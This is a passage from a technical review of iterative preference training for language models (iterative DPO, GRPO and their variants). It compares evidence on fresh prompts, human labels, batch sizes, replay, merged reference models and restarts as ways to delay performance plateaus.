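The number of tests mattered much more. Jiao and colleagues repeated the first round but capped the number of tests written by the policy at the number that came with each problem, about five on average. Accuracy was 14.8%, lower than before preference training. With all ten or so of the policy's tests, it was 17.4%, slightly higher than the 16.9% with the dataset's original tests. A small set of unreliable tests lets too many wrong programs pass, and a larger set can make up for errors in individual tests.

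Jiao and colleagues offer two explanations for plateaus in iterative DPO. The first is that the synthetic labels stop improving, as they did at about 67%. The second is that a growing share of the problems becomes too easy, while the model never answers the hardest ones correctly, so they yield no preference pairs. That leaves fewer problems of moderate difficulty, which they consider the most useful.

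Only the second explanation predicts that new problems will help, and only if enough of them are moderately difficult. The paper reports scores for each round but not the number of usable problems, so it doesn't show what share of the set was no longer usable when Mathstral stopped improving.

### The missing controlled comparison

A controlled test would start two runs from the same checkpoint. One run would reuse the prompts from earlier rounds, and the other would use unseen prompts from the same source. Both would use the same number of prompts, samples, preference pairs and training steps. No such comparison seems to have been published for iterative DPO.

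*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) uses a similar setup to test whether it is better to spend more of the labeling budget early or late. It divides the instructions from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, into three sets, one for each round, so no arm of the experiment repeats prompts.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) also reports an experiment that is easy to mistake for a test of fresh prompts. The researchers used a method called rDPO to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images as well as text. For each image and question, other models wrote a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A judge scored 32 answers against the checklist, and those with scores furthest apart became preference pairs.

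They then compared two ways of training on the resulting dataset. A model trained on all of it in a single stage scored 59.27 on their own benchmark. A model trained on three parts of it in sequence, with the reference model updated after each part, scored 61.01. Most of the difference was in reasoning, where the score rose from 48.6 to 51.6. The two models scored almost the same on perception and knowledge.

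Both versions used the same prompts, so the experiment tests whether training in stages helps. To test freshness, Yu and colleagues would have needed a third version that trained on one part three times. From the description, they also appear to have built the pairs before dividing them. If so, the later stages didn't use new answers from the updated policy, and the main difference was the reference model.

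Updating the reference model also lets the policy move further. In the ideal model from earlier, three rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ on the same reward equal one round with $\beta \approx 0.17$. Some of the 1.7-point advantage might therefore come from weaker overall restraint, which a single stage with a smaller $\beta$ could also provide. Without scores after each stage, we also can't tell whether the third stage added less than the first.

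### Replacing exhausted prompts in reinforcement learning

The closest controlled evidence comes from GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method. It doesn't form preference pairs, but it too gets no training signal from a prompt whose answers all receive the same reward.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, used this property to decide when to replace the prompts. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about diagrams, charts and tables. A program drew each image, wrote the question and computed the answer, so label quality did not depend on the policy. Training ran in windows of 100 updates. After at least three windows on the same set of tasks, the system replaced the whole set if either of two things had happened over the last two windows:

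- the number of distinct prompts whose answers received different rewards had dropped to 85% or less of its earlier value
- training accuracy had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

On the first set, the number of such prompts fell from 239 to 195 over three windows, which triggered a replacement. A second run continued from the same checkpoint with the old tasks. The scores are percentages averaged over eleven benchmarks.

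| Tasks after the third window | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set | 58.75 | 59.84 | 60.40 |
| Old set | 58.75 | 58.48 | 58.35 |

The run with the old tasks had stopped improving. In its next window, it failed the team's training checks twice, and the team halted it. At the same number of updates, new tasks gave a 2.05-point advantage over the old ones.

However, the new set also differed from the old one in size (400 tasks instead of 500) and in how the team constructed the tasks. Training accuracy fell from 57% to 35% after the change, so the new tasks may have been harder. The team also did only one training run per version.

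Most of the advantage came from answers that finished before the 8,192-token limit. Liu and colleagues separated the questions by whether both models had completed their answers. Questions that both completed contributed −0.60 points to the difference, and the rest contributed +2.66. New tasks seem to have helped the policy finish more often, but this breakdown shows no sign that they improved the answers it could already finish.

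A second model, MiMo-VL-7B, gained less from the change, scoring 60.71 with replacement and 60.01 without it. This 0.70-point difference is weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues regard a 0.79-point difference in another comparison as within their estimated training noise.

Replacing tasks more often did not help the first model either. A version that replaced its tasks after every window used 3,200 new tasks and scored 60.64 after eight windows, compared with 61.05 for the version that used 800. The two versions also used different methods to select tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of new tasks.

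In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a higher share of usable prompts at the start of a window did not produce a better model, which counts against the idea that usable prompts are the main constraint. They filled each new set with usable tasks, meaning those the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. After four windows, this version scored 58.39, compared with 60.29 for randomly chosen tasks and 57.89 for tasks the model always failed. These are single runs, and the filter may have changed the kinds of tasks as well as their difficulty.

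### Getting more out of solved problems

If new problems are scarce, a team can try to make the old ones useful again. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO on about 4,300 MATH problems. They kept only problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

Problems that a model solves in all eight samples may still be useful for training. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight samples right 43% of the time, and the next eight will include a mistake 57% of the time. Ordinary GRPO on these problems raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks from 35.8% to 38.7%, but the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was only 0.8 points.

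Yang and colleagues then changed the prompts, the answers or the rewards. The table gives the average over the eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Problems with irrelevant information added | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
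| Correct solutions with the final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Rephrasing the problems gave worse results than leaving them alone, so rewording problems is a poor substitute for using new ones. The most effective change kept the same problems but told the policy to write wrong solutions for two of the eight places in each group. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution also restored a difference in reward, but it lowered the 4B model's score below its starting point. That method penalizes sound reasoning along with the false answer.

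Over 80 steps of another run, the team found 443 more problems that the policy now always solved and added them, paired with wrong solutions, to the training set. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. There was no matching run without the added problems, so the result shows that the procedure can continue, but not how much the additions contributed.

The same idea could supply rejected answers for DPO, much as the past model did in the temporal self-rewarding experiment. It is still unclear whether this would extend an iterative DPO run. Mistakes the policy makes only on request may be easy to tell from its normal answers, in which case the pairs would add little after the first few updates. The method also doesn't help with problems the policy never solves, which need a correct answer from elsewhere, such as the human-written solutions that Pang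 and colleagues added.

### Fresh human labels in Llama 2 and Llama 3

For open-ended requests, a team that wants new labels must get them from people or a judge model. Meta's work on two earlier generations of models remains among the best-documented cases of repeated human labeling.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Newer versions of the chat model wrote the answers in later batches. These batches were also generally larger, because Meta had hired more people and its annotators had become faster. Meta also collected more multi-turn conversations to make the data more complex.

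Those fresh labels became harder to obtain. Over successive batches, annotators strongly preferred one answer in a smaller share of pairs, and the share they rated as nearly equal or could not decide on rose sharply. *Llama 2* attributes this to improvement in the models, which often gave two equally good answers. This is the same convergence described earlier, but with human labelers instead of language-model judges.

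Each useful pair also costs more to collect when fewer comparisons produce a clear preference. In a hypothetical case where annotators clearly prefer one answer in 60% of comparisons at first and 30% later, a team needs twice as many comparisons to get the same number of clear preferences.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described six rounds with several methods that could keep the answers in each pair distinct. The two answers to each prompt came from different models, which could differ in their training data and strengths. Some prompts also had an edited answer that ranked above the chosen one. Meta discarded pairs with similar answers and trained only on those whose chosen answer was rated better or significantly better. Later rounds used harder prompts that targeted the models' weak areas.

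Neither project can show whether fresh labels alone restore progress. In each Llama 3 round, the prompts, the human labels, the models that wrote the answers and the fine-tuning examples could all change, and the reward model trained on a larger collection of preferences. Any improvement could come from any of these changes. Meta would have had to compare new and old judgments of the same prompts and answers to isolate the effect of the labels, and collect an equal number of new labels on old prompts to isolate the effect of the prompts.

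Outside researchers can't easily run these comparisons. As of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. Simulated feedback is the nearest substitute. In Wolf and colleagues' PPO simulation, gains leveled off even though every round had new gold labels.

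## Do larger batches, retained data or a different starting point restore progress?

New prompts and labels are expensive, so a team may prefer to work with the data it has by resizing the rounds, keeping preference pairs from earlier ones, or changing which model a round starts from. Some of these changes raised scores well above those of the ordinary loop, although much of the evidence comes from experiments that each tested one model.

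### Three kinds of batch

A "larger batch" can mean an increase in any of three quantities:

- The number of prompts in a round. More prompts supply more pairs, which average out random labeling errors and cover more kinds of mistake.
- The number of samples per prompt. More samples turn some very hard or nearly solved prompts into usable ones, and they give the labeler a wider choice of answers.
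- The optimizer batch, which is the number of pairs that training averages over before each change to the weights. A larger one makes each update less noisy but brings in no new information.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time. By the formula for usable prompts, eight samples give a valid pair about 8% of the time, and 64 samples do so about 47% of the time. The cost is eight times as many answers to generate and label. A team with plenty of similar problems would get more usable prompts by spreading the same effort over more of them:

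| Sampling plan | Answers to generate | Expected usable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, 8 samples each | 8,000 | 77 |
| 1,000 problems, 64 samples each | 64,000 | 474 |
| 8,000 problems, 8 samples each | 64,000 | 618 |

Drawing extra samples per problem makes sense mainly when hard problems are scarce. Ending sampling once a problem has both a right and a wrong answer would cut the average from 64 samples per problem to about 47. But a right answer that appears only once in 64 samples may be a lucky guess, and a check of the final answer would still label it as the preferred response.

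With graded scores, drawing more samples widens the gap between the best and worst answers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap grows from about 2.8 standard deviations with 8 samples to 4.7 with 64. The wider gap helps when the labeler is unreliable on close pairs, but more samples also make a badly overrated answer more likely to get the top score, as the tornado answer did among 100 samples scored by Gao and colleagues' proxy. Ordinary loops still leveled off with 32 samples per problem in B-STaR and 50 in DIVE.

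The optimizer batch size affects how far a round can move the policy. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 20,000 pairs a round in batches of 256, or about 78 updates. *TPMM-DPO* used about 12,000 pairs a round in batches of 8, or about 1,500 updates. Both used the same peak learning rate and the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients so that the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. A round with fewer pairs may therefore move the policy much further if its batches are smaller.

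### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Shen and colleagues tested round size directly by dividing a fixed total number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated new instructions based on those in UltraFeedback, then several answers to each. PairRM, an existing reward model, ranked the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair.

Training in more rounds with fewer pairs each reached a higher peak and was more stable. Beyond a certain point, smaller rounds brought only marginal improvement, and switching frequently between generating answers and training on them complicated the software. The team settled on 20,000 pairs a round.

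Shen and colleagues suggest that the small rounds worked better because both the answers and the reference model were more recent, but their comparison does not separate these two effects. As with the staged rDPO training, some of the benefit could also come from letting the policy move further from its starting point. A single round with a smaller $\beta$ would test this.

The timing of a plateau also depends on whether it is counted in rounds or in pairs. Suppose one run uses 20,000 pairs a round and peaks in round six, while another uses 60,000 and peaks in round two. The first run peaks four rounds later, but each policy has trained on 120,000 pairs at its peak.

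Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tested fully online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers at every training step, the highest possible update frequency. On Math500, updating every step and updating every 100 steps worked about equally well, and both beat not updating at all.

Both experiments suggest that more frequent updates help only up to a point. Very small rounds could do harm, since Kim and colleagues' theory guarantees progress only when each batch is large enough. Neither experiment shows that with smaller rounds, the plateau comes after more preference pairs.

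### Longer answers and a changed loss

*AIPO* reports that extra rounds of training made answers longer, and that excessive length could lower performance and prevent continued improvement. Answers were already longer after a single stage of training Mistral-7B on 60,000 pairs of its own answers. They averaged 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 after training on other models' answers with the same instructions and ranker. The raw win rate was 25.2%, compared with 16.4%, but the length-controlled win rate differed less, at 23.7% compared with 20.8%.

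Shen and colleagues suspect that the policy's own answers are too similar for ordinary DPO. They argue that the reward model cannot reliably rank such similar answers, but DPO still pushes hard to separate them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policy's chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs from other models. The starting model also assigned both of the policy's answers about the same probability, typically 76% per token, compared with 32% for chosen answers and 15% for rejected ones in the outside pairs. The experiments don't establish that similarity causes the extra length.

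Their loss changes how much each pair counts. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The first part of the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. When a round begins with the policy equal to the reference model, a pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$, so pairs get more weight if the reference model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

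Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so the change also slightly discourages length. At the average probability per token in these experiments, a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gives $s_{\text{ref}} \approx -27$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.47. The explicit length penalty of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, would reduce it to 0.12.

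The change can also strengthen existing mistakes. If the reference model has learned to favor a certain kind of answer for a bad reason, and the labeler shares that bias, pairs that reflect it receive extra weight.

The second part of the loss rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, as in Pang and colleagues' work. Without it, the new loss lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. On Mistral-Nemo, a 12B model, adding it to the new loss gave clearly better scores at the same length, but adding it to ordinary DPO made little difference.

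Shen and colleagues then ran the full method on other models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for the self-play method SPPO, which used the same prompt source and reward model. With Mistral-7B, it reached 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for SPPO. The team reported the round with the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, one of their test benchmarks, so the scores may be slightly too high.

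On Mistral-7B, the full method beat the best single-stage result by 9.6 points in raw win rate and 3.6 points in length-controlled win rate. The length-controlled gain is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the answers were 14% longer, so the new loss did not eliminate the length problem there. Mistral-7B also improved less than Llama 3 or Gemma, so the team concluded that sustained gains need a stronger starting model.

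### Keeping earlier pairs

Replay mixes pairs from earlier training into each new round. It can preserve abilities that the latest pairs don't cover, and it can bring back labels from a more trusted source. But the old answers may no longer resemble what the policy writes.

In their DICE runs, Chen and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which the starting models had already trained on. They drew a share $\gamma$ of each round's pairs from this set (replay) and the rest from the policy's new answers. On Zephyr 7B, they tried shares of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and 50% worked best. The next table shows the separate effects of replay and the length penalty after one round. Lengths are as AlpacaEval counts them.

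| Length penalty | New pairs only: win rate (%) | Length | Half old pairs: win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 2,570 | 15.92 | 2,600 |
| As chosen for DICE | 18.88 | 2,109 | 19.03 | 1,848 |
| Twice as strong | 14.40 | 876 | 14.91 | 1,185 |

With the chosen length penalty, replay raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.15 points, or about one comparison out of 805. Without a penalty it added 2.6 points, which is less than two standard errors. The penalty made a much larger difference than replay. Replay also didn't prevent the third-round fall, since the Zephyr series that dropped to 14.02% had begun with this half-and-half mix.

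Training only on the old pairs was worse, and updating the reference model did not make up for the lack of new answers. Zephyr's win rate rose from 12.69% to 13.40% in the first round, then fell in the second to 4.58% with an updated reference model and 4.96% without one. Llama 3 did better, but even with an updated reference model it gained almost nothing in the second round, going from 22.29% to 22.50%.

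Replay can also cause problems when the reference model is updated between rounds. Suppose a round widens the difference between a pair's two log ratios by 10, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model stays fixed, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the updated policy becomes the reference model, the weight returns to 0.5, so replaying the pair pushes the policy in the same direction as hard as before. This is a reason to limit how often a pair is replayed, though it cannot be the main reason for Zephyr's collapse, which also occurred with a fixed reference model.

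Ahuja and colleagues built a more selective system for rewriting Lean proofs in *ImProver 2*:

1. The policy writes new candidates for each theorem.
2. A theorem is eligible for replay if an earlier round produced a valid, improved proof of it.
3. The system adjusts the mix of theorems until a target share comes from the eligible ones. If there are too many, it removes the easiest. If there are too few, it swaps some of the others for eligible theorems from earlier rounds.
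4. For replayed theorems, it can add the old candidates to the new ones or use the old ones alone.
5. It drops theorems that the policy now improves too often, then pairs the best proofs with failures and with less improved proofs.

The team added a replay buffer to prevent collapse and allow steady improvement over many rounds, and tuned the replay share for every round. All three series still ended below their peaks. Even with old valid proofs retained, the share of test theorems with a rewrite that Lean accepted fell from 75.4% before training to 36.8% after the third round when the goal was fewer dependencies. The main experiments do not include a series without replay, so the buffer may still have delayed the decline.

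Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found the clearest benefit of retained data in this literature. They used pooled preferences to train the reward model rather than the policy, though pooling also gave the reward model more comparisons.

### Merging past models into the reference

Most loops use the latest policy both as the starting weights and as the reference model for the next round. *TPMM-DPO* replaces the reference model with a weighted average of all the policies so far:

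$$\theta^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t = 1$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes the policy's weights after round $t$. The method learns the coefficients $\alpha_t$ from preference pairs by favoring mixtures that give chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The old policies stay frozen during this step. An entropy bonus discourages mixtures that rely on one policy alone.

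If the next round starts training from the latest policy, the log ratios no longer start at zero. Pairs that earlier rounds already separated start with a lower weight, so updates remain partly limited, as they were in earlier rounds.

On Llama 3.2 3B with 10% of labels flipped, the learned mixture had a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% after three rounds, compared with 31.6% for a simple average of past models and 23.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO had peaked at 28.7% in its second round, which is the fairer baseline. The simple average beat that peak by 2.9 points, or about 1.4 standard errors with 1,000 test prompts, and the learned mixture beat it by 10.1 points, or almost five standard errors.

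The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. Both methods are identical in the first round because there are no past policies to merge yet.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Round 2, ordinary | Round 2, merged | Round 3, ordinary | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
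| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Merging helped even when no labels were flipped, so it must do more than protect against this added noise. The gains still shrank in that case, from 8.2 points to 7.9 and then 4.7. With 70% of labels flipped, most point the wrong way, so a policy that learns from them should get worse. Merging reduced this decline, perhaps only by keeping the policy from moving as far.

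On prompts from UltraFeedback, the merged method finished at 58.7%, 1.3 points above ordinary DPO's second-round peak. It avoided ordinary DPO's later fall to 51.1% but did not clearly raise the peak. rDPO, which changes the loss to account for flipped labels, reached 65.9% on the main test, compared with 68.4% for the merged method. The difference is little more than one standard error.

A moderate entropy bonus worked best. With no bonus, the method nearly selected a single past policy, and the win rate was 63.0%. With the largest bonus, the coefficients became nearly equal, and the win rate was 64.8%. *TPMM-DPO* reports the best of six settings on the same test used to choose it, which may exaggerate the method's advantage. The paper also doesn't compare merging with ordinary DPO at a larger $\beta$, so merging may help partly by restraining the policy more strongly.

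### Restarting from the first model

A team can prevent drift from accumulating by restarting every round from the original weights. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared restarting with continuing from the latest model. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was first trained on 100 preference pairs that favored a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, emotional tone. In later cycles, the chosen answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for trait strength and coherence on a 100-point scale.

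When each cycle continued from the previous model, optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, sometimes to the top of the scale. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misaligned behavior hardly grew at all. Optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs a cycle. Replacing the original model's rejected answers with a more recent model's did not stop the growth.

When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. The exception was with a constant learning rate and many more pairs, where the traits grew only through the second cycle. Each restart reset both the reference model and the starting weights, so either one could explain the difference.

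Continuing training also degraded the output of some runs. Most runs in which optimism grew remained fairly coherent, but coherence dropped sharply in three runs with 120 or 160 pairs a cycle and low values of $\beta$. The range of likely next tokens also narrowed in those three, although it had widened in other runs where the trait grew. In a run with the mystical tone, coherence fell only a little, but the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle and the style grew repetitive. Some damage may therefore show up in sentence length but not in a coherence score.

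This experiment measures drift rather than improvement, because the newest model's answers always count as better, whatever their quality. It still suggests why restarting only partly helps. Useful changes accumulate over rounds just as unwanted ones do, and a restart removes both.

In the ideal example with a starting accuracy of 20% and $\beta = 0.5$, accuracy reaches 65%, 93% and 99% over three rounds if each round continues from the previous round's model. If every round restarts from the original model with the same reward, each one ends at 65%. Later rounds can then improve only through better data or labels, as in the PPO simulation of Wolf and colleagues.

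### Which changes raised the peak?

| Change | Effect on the peak | Effect on later decline | Models behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rounds (Shen and colleagues) | higher, up to a point | more stable training, no clear delay | Mistral-7B |
| New loss (Shen and colleagues) | higher at equal length | not isolated | Mistral-Nemo for the loss, seven models for the full method |
| Half old pairs (Chen and colleagues) | no clear change with a length penalty | third-round fall still occurred | Zephyr 7B |
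| Replay buffer (Ahuja and colleagues) | not isolated | late falls still occurred | one 7B model |
| Simple average as reference (*TPMM-DPO*) | no clear change | no fall within three rounds | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Learned mixture as reference (*TPMM-DPO*) | higher | no fall at up to 30% flipped labels, softer decline at 70% | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Restarts with DPO (Roe and colleagues) | quality not measured | stopped most trait growth | Qwen3-4B |

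The learned mixture has the best evidence of raising peak performance and preventing a decline in the third round, but that evidence comes from only one small model trained for three rounds.

Smaller rounds and merged references both helped, even though smaller rounds update the reference model more often, which lets the policy move further from the original model, and merging in old policies holds it back. The two experiments may have begun on opposite sides of the best distance from the original model. With only 78 updates in a 20,000-pair round, Mistral-7B may have had room to move further, while 1,500 updates a round may have taken Llama 3.2 3B too far. If so, neither remedy would work everywhere, and a team would need to know how far its policy has moved before choosing one.
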